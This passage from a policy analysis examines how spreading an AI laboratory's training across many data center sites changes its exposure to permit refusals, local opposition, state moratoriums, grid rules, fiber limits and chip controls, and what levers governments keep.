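If each site's permit has an independent 30 percent chance of being refused, the standard deviation of the share of sites a laboratory loses is 46 percentage points with one site and about 10 points with 23. A laboratory with one site gets either all of its power or none, and has a 30 percent chance of getting none. With 23 sites, it has only about a 2 percent chance of losing more than half of them, but its chance of keeping all 23 is less than 1 in 3,000.

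This calculation assumes 23 separate decisions. If a US state or a grid operator refuses all its sites together, there are fewer decisions and each one matters more. The next table keeps p at 0.3 and uses the actual sizes of Epoch's sites.

| Who decides | Separate decisions | Average share kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different authority for each site | 23 | 70% | 10 points |
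| Each US state | 9 | 70% | 18 points |
| Each grid area | 4 | 70% | 34 points |
| The national government | 1 | 70% | 46 points |

The laboratory loses most of the benefit of dispersal if grid areas decide on permits, because there is a 30 percent chance that a refusal in PJM alone removes 71 percent of the network. If the national government decides, spreading the network across 23 sites does not reduce the risk.

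### Applying for spare sites

A dispersed laboratory can also apply for more sites than it needs. If each application has a 30 percent chance of refusal (p = 0.3), the laboratory would have to apply for 33 sites to get 23 on average, and for 38 sites, totaling about 16.5 GW, to have at least a 90 percent chance of getting 23. A laboratory that wanted a single 10 GW campus would need two applications, totaling 20 GW, for a similar chance of success, and it would first have to find two places that could power such a campus.

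Spare applications cost money. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the first group study of grid requests in Texas. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a customer that withdraws would get back only 20 percent of what remains of its deposit. On those terms, withdrawing from 15 average-sized spare sites could cost about $260 million in deposits, plus whatever the utilities had already spent. That is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $300 billion that 10 GW of data centers would cost.

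Spare sites do not help against a decision that covers every site. If such a decision has probability q, and each permit is otherwise refused with probability p, the average share of sites kept falls to (1 − q) × (1 − p), and no number of spares can raise the chance of a complete network above 1 − q. With a 10 percent risk of a national ban, for example, a laboratory could apply for a thousand sites and still have a 10 percent chance of getting none.

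### How often local opposition stops a project

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition "blocked or delayed" 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. This is the most widely quoted figure on the subject, but some reports treat the delayed projects as stopped. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), for instance, says towns "stopped the construction" of $130 billion of infrastructure.

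For the same three months, Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counted at least 20 canceled projects, worth $41.7 billion and needing at least 3.5 GW. An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted blocked and delayed projects separately over two years. It found that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed another $46 billion.

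Later figures come from three trackers. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's figures, and *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Length News, 2026) gives Heatmap's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Value |
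|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| First | Heatmap | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Third | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap's value for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so these totals are only rough. Planned investment is public for only about 60 percent of projects. Exponent (2025) notes that Data Center Watch compiled its earlier report partly with AI tools and didn't attribute every cancellation or suspension directly to opposition.

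Even so, the figures give a rough idea of p. Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects met some opposition in 2025 and at least 25, or about a quarter, were canceled. For 2026, Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the opposed projects were canceled. For a site that already has organized opponents, p might therefore be 0.25 to 0.5.

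For a site chosen at random, p is probably lower. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations Heatmap recorded in the first nine months of 2026 total $260 billion, about 9 percent of that value. The comparison mixes two trackers, and some of the remaining projects will run into trouble later, so 9 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

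If each permit application had a 10% chance of being refused, a laboratory would need about 26 applications to get 23 sites on average. With a 50% chance of refusal, it would need 46.

### Who refuses, and whether refusals are independent

Local authorities stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count for the third quarter, seven by formal denial and four through a zoning ban. Developers withdrew the other five. A withdrawal can have several causes. The largest project canceled in the first quarter was a 1 GW data center near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion. The local planning board voted against it in October 2025, but the developers withdrew only in February, after the governor proposed regulating AI.

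A local vote against a data center doesn't always stop it from being built. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began a few weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026).

The model's assumption of independence looks too optimistic, because one proposal can prompt restrictions nearby. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several cases. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbors, although nobody had proposed anything in Harpersville. Independence County, Arkansas, which also had no specific proposal, has banned data centers through 2031 because its water supply is limited.

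A laboratory that keeps its plans secret until the last moment could therefore find that a town has already ruled out such sites. Two of its sites in the same area are also more likely to fail together than two in different regions, so nearby spares are less valuable.

Refused permits may also affect a developer's other sites through its lenders. The Swedish article *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, published by Dagens PS, reports that American banks now look more closely at local support and permits before they finance a data center. If several refusals made lenders nervous about a developer, its other sites could cost more or be delayed.

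Many places remain available, however. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums. The United States has more than 38,000 local authorities of these kinds, so the bans cover less than 1 percent of them. That percentage understates the bans' effect, because most of the 38,000 have no suitable land or grid connection, but it suggests that local bans alone are far from blocking construction nationwide.

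### Whether smaller sites meet less opposition

An essay in the Observer argues that a modest data center rarely drains an aquifer or draws a crowd to a zoning hearing, so spreading computing over smaller sites would reduce conflict. Its author works on distributed training, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is plausible for the sizes he compares, a locally owned 30 MW facility and a 500 MW campus.

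Epoch's sites, at about 436 MW on average, are much closer to the campus. The University of Florida cites a FERC figure of nearly 80 MW for the average data center that entered service in 2025. A site in Epoch's network would be about five times that size, and its neighbors would have little reason to care that it was only 4 percent of a training run.

Some evidence suggests that larger projects are canceled more often. The projects in Industrial Info Resources' count average a little under $1 billion each. The ones canceled in the first quarter averaged about $2 billion, and those in Relae's count for the third quarter about $4 billion. But trackers that rely on press reports probably miss small cancellations, and different trackers may value the same project differently. These averages don't give a refusal rate by size.

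Smaller data centers do not always win approval more easily than larger ones. In February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, unanimously rejected a proposal for a 27,000-square-foot data center less than two weeks after it became public. More than 300 people came to a meeting in a room built for 80. The council restored the city's original plan for a park on the site, so the location may have mattered more than the size. The vastly larger project in Box Elder County, Utah, won its vote despite local protests.

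A laboratory that splits its run faces more hearings. According to Heatmap, projects worth roughly $1 trillion now face sustained or meaningful opposition, about a third of the planned investment tracked by Industrial Info Resources. If a third of Epoch's sites met organized opposition, the laboratory would face seven or eight local disputes at once. It would need lawyers and local staff for each, and opponents in one town could cite its mistakes in another.

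Each dispute would matter less, however. Opponents can stop a training run planned for a single campus by winning once, but they would have to win in many towns to substantially slow one spread across a dispersed network. The laboratory can also abandon the most hostile places early, while a developer with only one suitable site has to offer the neighbors better terms or fight to the end.

### The Texas pause

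On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the state's main grid, and a halt to new approvals until the audit was complete. The order covered AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, and it had no minimum size, so a developer could not have avoided it by splitting one campus into twenty smaller ones.

Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record peak demand of 91 GW. About 90 percent of the requested power was for data centers. Developers could never have built most of those projects, so the pause on data center connections held back far less computing than the total implies.

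Developers also had two possible ways to avoid ERCOT's process. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and according to National Law Review, sites running entirely on their own generators might be exempt. Mondaq's legal commentary advised developers in a hurry to consider alternatives to the process.

The second option, generating power from gas on site, soon became harder too. On-site gas plants need air permits, and on September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data center projects as well. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, advocacy groups noticed that some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

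Environmental permitting resumed in November. The agency has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The status of grid approvals is less clear. The environmental agency said ERCOT had finished its audit, but Scripps News reports that ERCOT had only finished collecting information on community impacts, one of several subjects Abbott asked about. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on December 10 and discuss them with the state's utility commission a week later.

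The pause could also return. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules.

A few months' delay does little harm to a laboratory that already expects to wait years for a grid connection. An open-ended moratorium would do more harm, especially to an operator that had concentrated its sites in Texas because the grid there has more spare capacity. Such an operator would need less backup power but would expose more of its network to one governor's decision.

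### Moratoriums in other US states

In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centers that draw 50 MW or more, which Jefferson Public Radio describes as the first statewide moratorium of its kind. The pause would cover all of Epoch's sites. Smaller sites, which can still go ahead, might suit reinforcement learning better than synchronous pretraining.

In early 2026, Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 other US states. The proposals came from both parties, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting a ban.

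None of Epoch's plants is in Texas or New York, so the two pauses would have left its network intact. Similar orders in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia would remove 61 percent of the network and lengthen the training run to 256 days. A laboratory with a single campus would be affected only by an order in its own state.

A federal moratorium would reach all nine states at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in 2026.

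### Where refused projects go

The developer of a canceled project may abandon it or build the same capacity somewhere else. The trackers' totals don't show which, because they cover only what communities stopped. Whether the capacity gets built elsewhere matters more to a laboratory's total computing than the cancellation itself.

Refusals appear to have slowed growth without stopping it. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) puts the capacity canceled in 2025 at 4.7 GW or more. Dagens PS reports that Goldman Sachs expects US data center power demand to grow from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, an increase more than seven times the canceled capacity. Goldman also expects only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for next year to open on time, so developers will probably lose more capacity to delay than to refusal.

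Cancellations have grown a lot since 2025, though. Heatmap counted $260 billion in canceled projects by the end of September, which would be about 22 GW at the first quarter's ratio of about $12 billion per gigawatt. If the dollar values include chips, the ratio would be about $30 billion per gigawatt and the total closer to 9 GW. Either total is large enough to matter to the biggest developers, even if many of the canceled projects would never have been built anyway.

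Refusals don't seem to have singled out training. The Texas order covered every type of data center, and local complaints are mostly about water, noise, land and electricity bills, which don't depend on what the chips compute. These measures also apply mainly to new projects. A laboratory that lost a planned site could move customer services or experiments out of an existing data center and use the space for training, as long as the links between sites were fast enough.

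A laboratory could also look for sites abroad, but some of the same restrictions are appearing there. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale facilities, the largest kind of data center, and that Denmark has approved a law that could put data centers at the back of the queue for electricity. Scotland cited Ireland, where rising demand for electricity had led to a ban. Sites in several countries would need separate approvals, but those decisions may not be fully independent either if countries copy one another's restrictions.

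## What a government can still control when sites are dispersed

Refusing one site does little to a dispersed training run, so a government needs to act on something all the sites need. It could regulate every site above a certain size, count a company's sites together, restrict the fiber between them, or limit the supply of chips. Chips are the most promising target because spreading a run over more sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Most of these powers belong to national governments, and in the United States several would require a new law.

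### Size thresholds

Under a size threshold, every site above a certain number of megawatts must meet extra requirements. Texas set one in Senate Bill 6, its 2025 law on large electricity customers. The threshold is 75 MW, and the state's utility commission may lower it, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law applies the threshold to the total load "at a single site", so a company's other sites don't count toward it.

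In October 2025, the US Energy Secretary sought a lower threshold, directing FERC, the national grid regulator, to consider standard procedures for connecting large customers, which FERC describes as generally those above 20 MW. FERC didn't adopt a national rule and instead issued its June 2026 orders to the six regional grid operators. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) note in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* that FERC claimed no new authority over retail customers. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted.

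FERC's 2026 order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, suggests a threshold of 50 MW per site. Several grid connections to the same site would count together, but separate sites would not. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM has since proposed the same figure. According to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* (2026), California set a much lower threshold for a new law that only requires data centers to report information such as their energy use.

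A 10 GW run would need far more than the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example to stay below any of these lines.

| Rule | Threshold for one site | Sites needed to stay below it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | 134 | In force |
| FERC's suggestion to PJM | 50 MW | 201 | Proposed by PJM |
| Energy Department proposal | More than 20 MW | 500 | Not adopted nationally |
| California reporting law | 10 MW | 1,001 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

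Even the smallest of Epoch's sites, at 307 MW, is four times the Texas threshold. Using 134 sites would also require much more network equipment. Every link, however short, needs optical modules at both ends, so 134 links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) would need about 2 million modules. That is roughly ten times the whole industry's forecast shipments for 2026, and would cost about $10 billion. With 500 sites, each would have too few servers to support such fast links. If a site's number of network ports is proportional to its power, each link could carry at most about 1.4 Pbps, and synchronous training would take at least 17 percent longer unless communication overlapped with computing.

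For now, crossing a threshold mostly means that customers have to submit technical data, pay fees upfront and wait for a study, which FERC thinks should take no more than 60 to 90 days. New York's pause on sites above 50 MW is an exception.

Some proposed rules favor smaller sites. According to Holland & Knight, the Southwest Power Pool wants to cap other customers' contributions to a large user's grid upgrades at $25 million for each point where the grid delivers power. Ten 500 MW sites could receive up to $250 million in total, while a 5 GW campus with one delivery point could receive at most $25 million.

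### Rules that add up a company's sites

A government could apply a threshold to the combined power demand of all sites under common control, so that companies could not avoid it by splitting their demand across sites. A laboratory with 134 sites of just under 75 MW would then count as a single 10 GW customer.

Michigan has a rule of this kind, but it covers only the territory of one utility, Consumers Energy. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025) explains that the rule applies to customers needing at least 100 MW. Sites of 20 MW or more with the same owner count together toward that threshold. If a company had five 25 MW sites in the territory, the rule would cover all of them. If two of the five were in another utility's territory, only 75 MW would count and the rule wouldn't apply.

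Customers above the threshold must sign contracts for at least 15 years and pay for 80 percent of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. The rule protects other customers from paying for equipment that a data center no longer needs, but it doesn't give the utility or the commission a new reason to refuse a data center.

In Indiana, the utility Indiana Michigan Power has a similar rule for facilities of at least 70 MW, or for companies whose facilities total at least 150 MW, according to Utility Dive. New York's grid operator proposes to add up only sites that are within two miles of each other and closely connected on the grid, according to Holland & Knight. That would cover a campus divided between neighboring plots, but not a network spread across several regions.

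No US law in force appears to count a company's sites together nationwide. The closest thing is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would treat everything one company controls on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as a single data center. It doesn't say whether a fiber link would make two distant sites "connected", but that would make little difference to a training run, because the moratorium also covers any facility used to develop AI models "at scale", whatever its power. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to advance in either house.

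A US state could add up only the sites within its borders. FERC leaves retail service and siting to the states, as it showed when it rejected PJM's curtailment plan. So a nationwide rule would probably need an act of Congress.

Congress would also have to decide whether to count sites by owner or by user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 but shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, so counting by owner would reveal little about how much power each laboratory can use. California's reporting law has this problem because it applies to whoever runs the facility day to day, regardless of who rents space there.

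Grid operators may learn more from rules against duplicate requests. Texas requires large customers to disclose whether they have made a "substantially similar" request elsewhere, and FERC has suggested that PJM do the same. The purpose is to identify developers who apply in several places but intend to build only once, so it's unclear whether the rules would cover 23 requests from a laboratory that intends to build all 23 sites.

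Some regulations measure a training run in calculations instead of megawatts. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Such a threshold applies to the whole run, wherever the chips are. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that regulators may struggle to enforce it if several cloud companies each see only part of a run. The paper recommends that providers check customers' identities, monitor workloads and share information with each other. It finds that work on the first two is progressing too slowly.

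### Cutting power to sites that already operate

Permits mainly affect new sites, but grid operators can also reduce how much power existing ones use. PJM has proposed connecting some customers sooner if they agree to cut their use within five minutes of being told to. Holland & Knight reports that a customer would be suspended from the service for 120 days after one failure to comply and would lose it after a second.

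A 120-day suspension would last longer than a typical frontier training run. But a suspension at one average site in Epoch's network would remove only about 4 percent of the laboratory's power, while an instruction to every site in PJM's territory would affect 71 percent.

These powers exist to keep the grid reliable, so PJM couldn't use them just to slow an AI laboratory down. Fox 32 Chicago quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner as saying that grid operators should cut customers off only when necessary, after exhausting voluntary reductions.

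PJM's proposal would also make on-site power plants less useful for avoiding its rules. A retail customer could subtract at most 50 MW of its own generation from the grid use that PJM counts, though the proposal would exempt some existing contracts and some types of plant.

### The fiber between sites

No single US authority approves a long-distance fiber route. The builder needs permission from whoever controls each stretch of land, which may include road authorities, railroads, private owners and federal agencies. Any of them can cause delays, as a railroad did on Zayo's Texas route.

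One county's refusal would rarely stop a fiber route, because the builder could usually go around the county. At $59,000 to $88,000 per kilometer, a 100 km detour would cost $6 million to $9 million and delay the signal by half a millisecond. A county therefore has even less control over the fiber than over the sites.

National governments have more control over undersea links. Undersea cables need a federal license to land in the United States, and the 6 Pbps of bandwidth in Epoch's training run would take 30 cables with the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. A US laboratory that wanted to include overseas sites in a similar run would need the government's cooperation.

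Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told Transformer that the construction of new fiber on this scale would be easy to track. This argument is weaker when the fiber is already in the ground. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the United States has large amounts of unused "dark fibre", which companies could use to connect their data centers. Leasing it requires no digging, so regulators would have to learn about the lease from the fiber's owner.

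Methods that exchange less data weaken this lever much further. With Streaming DiLoCo, each link in Epoch's example would need one fiber pair instead of 120, and an ordinary business connection would be enough for reinforcement learning (RL) sites. Restricting connections that small would also affect banks, hospitals and other businesses that use them.

Fiber restrictions would therefore mainly affect synchronous pretraining. If DiLoCo works as well for frontier models as Google's smaller tests suggest, a government could not rely on these restrictions to limit pretraining either.

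### What governments can see

Large sites remain visible when a network is dispersed. The Vanguard USA cites a study estimating that 403 large US data centers used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year. That is an average of 9.4 GW in total, or about 23 MW per data center. A 10 GW training run would therefore use about as much as all 403, and each of Epoch's sites would use more than ten times as much as the average data center in the study.

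Authorities are also collecting better records. Since October 2026, utilities have had to report their largest single-site customers to a PJM registry, and California's new law will add annual energy reports. These records show how much power a site uses but not whether its chips are training a model. To find that out, a government would need more information from the operator or its cloud provider.

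Heim and Pilz argue that fears of losing track of frontier training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing capacity for it, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record how much computing their customers use. In December 2025, Epoch AI similarly expected governments to be able to regulate frontier training fairly easily as long as only a handful of large companies could afford it, whether those companies used a few enormous sites or many large ones connected by dedicated fiber.

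The argument is convincing for pretraining at gigawatt scale but, as Transformer's article acknowledges, less so for RL, which may not need large sites or special fiber. Cursor's run, for example, used clusters on two continents and didn't need a huge campus. A government could still find such a run through the companies that provide the computers, but it would have to watch more customers and cooperate with other countries.

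Satellite images can reveal a 400 MW campus, but they don't give a government the legal power to close it. Heim and Pilz answer the worry that governments won't know who is training frontier models, but a government that knows about every site may still be unable to refuse enough of them to slow a laboratory down.

Multi-site training involves at least one company that a government can hold responsible. A national government with the necessary legal power could order that company to stop training at all its sites in the country. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* presents internet training as the greater concern, because a network without a central coordinator might have nobody to receive such an order. No training network was fully decentralized when the paper appeared in 2025, but some developers were aiming for that.

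Epoch points out that regulating large data centers can't control models small enough to train over the internet, even if the networks that train them stay behind the frontier. The maximum size of these models will rise as the networks grow.

### The chip supply

A laboratory that spreads training across many sites still needs as many chips as it would at one site, and may need more if DiLoCo makes training less efficient. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* therefore expects chip export controls to remain useful, and suggests that they could also cover memory performance and the equipment that connects chips within a server.

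Chips are easier to track than electricity because few companies supply them. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that all the AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon were equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU. Epoch's 10 GW run would use 3.7 million GPUs. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, together they would equal almost a quarter of the 15.7 million, and suppliers could hardly overlook an order that large.

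The United States can use this lever more directly than most countries because these three companies are American. But export controls apply to foreign sales, so they don't limit the chips an American laboratory buys for its sites at home. A government that wanted to hold back its own laboratories would need a law on domestic purchases, or some other limit on how many chips each company could use. A law on purchases would do little about the chips a company already owned.

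Export controls could still stop a laboratory from avoiding domestic limits by building abroad. Sanders's bill would both pause construction at home and ban exports of AI data center hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. A country that doesn't make advanced chips or control their export could refuse sites on its own territory, but it couldn't prevent a laboratory from installing the same chips elsewhere.

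### What a public project still gains

A public AI project could also spread its training over many sites, with the same small loss of efficiency as a private laboratory. Government support could still help the project, but some forms of support would not hold back its rivals.

| Possible advantage | Does it depend on refusing rivals? |
|---|---|
| Faster approvals | No |
| One undivided campus | Not to build it, but to make it an advantage over rivals |
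| First claim on new power | In effect, yes, while power is scarce |
| Faster growth in total computing | Only if the project can't grow faster through its own spending |

Faster approvals are the simplest to provide. The federal government could build on its own land, where local zoning generally doesn't bind it, and give the project's permits priority. Private laboratories could still apply elsewhere. California already offers faster treatment to some data centers without refusing others. According to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws*, the governor can certify projects for quicker court review if they meet strict conditions. One condition is enough energy storage to cover peak demand for four hours, or 4 gigawatt-hours for a 1 GW campus. Several of California's new laws also exempt certain public projects, but it is unclear whether an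 AI training project would qualify.

With a single campus, the project wouldn't have to split its training run across sites, but that would give it a lead only if its rivals couldn't build a campus as large. Reserving the best federal site would take away only one of their options. SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would keep the large campuses they already have, so the government would also have to prevent them from expanding. Even then, avoiding the split would put the project only a few weeks ahead.

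First claim on new electricity could be more valuable, but it would leave less for other customers. National Law Review reports that PJM plans a special procurement of up to 6,831 MW, the shortfall in its July 2026 auction. A 5 GW public project would take almost three-quarters of this new capacity, which is due in service by the 2032/2033 delivery year. Many private laboratories would have to wait longer, even if they were not formally refused. A project that paid for additional power plants would displace fewer customers, but it would still compete with them for turbines, transformers and construction workers.

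Federal rules also forbid undue preference in transmission service, so a grid operator would need a better reason than public ownership to put one customer first. It may be able to give priority to a category of projects if it can show a need. For example, FERC approved a faster PJM process for a limited number of power plants that could quickly relieve the region's shortage, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Congress could go further by giving a public AI project explicit priority by law.

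The public project would gain most if its computing grew much faster than its rivals'. It might do this by outspending them, without restricting them, but private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Otherwise, the government would have to limit the rivals' total power or chips across all their sites.
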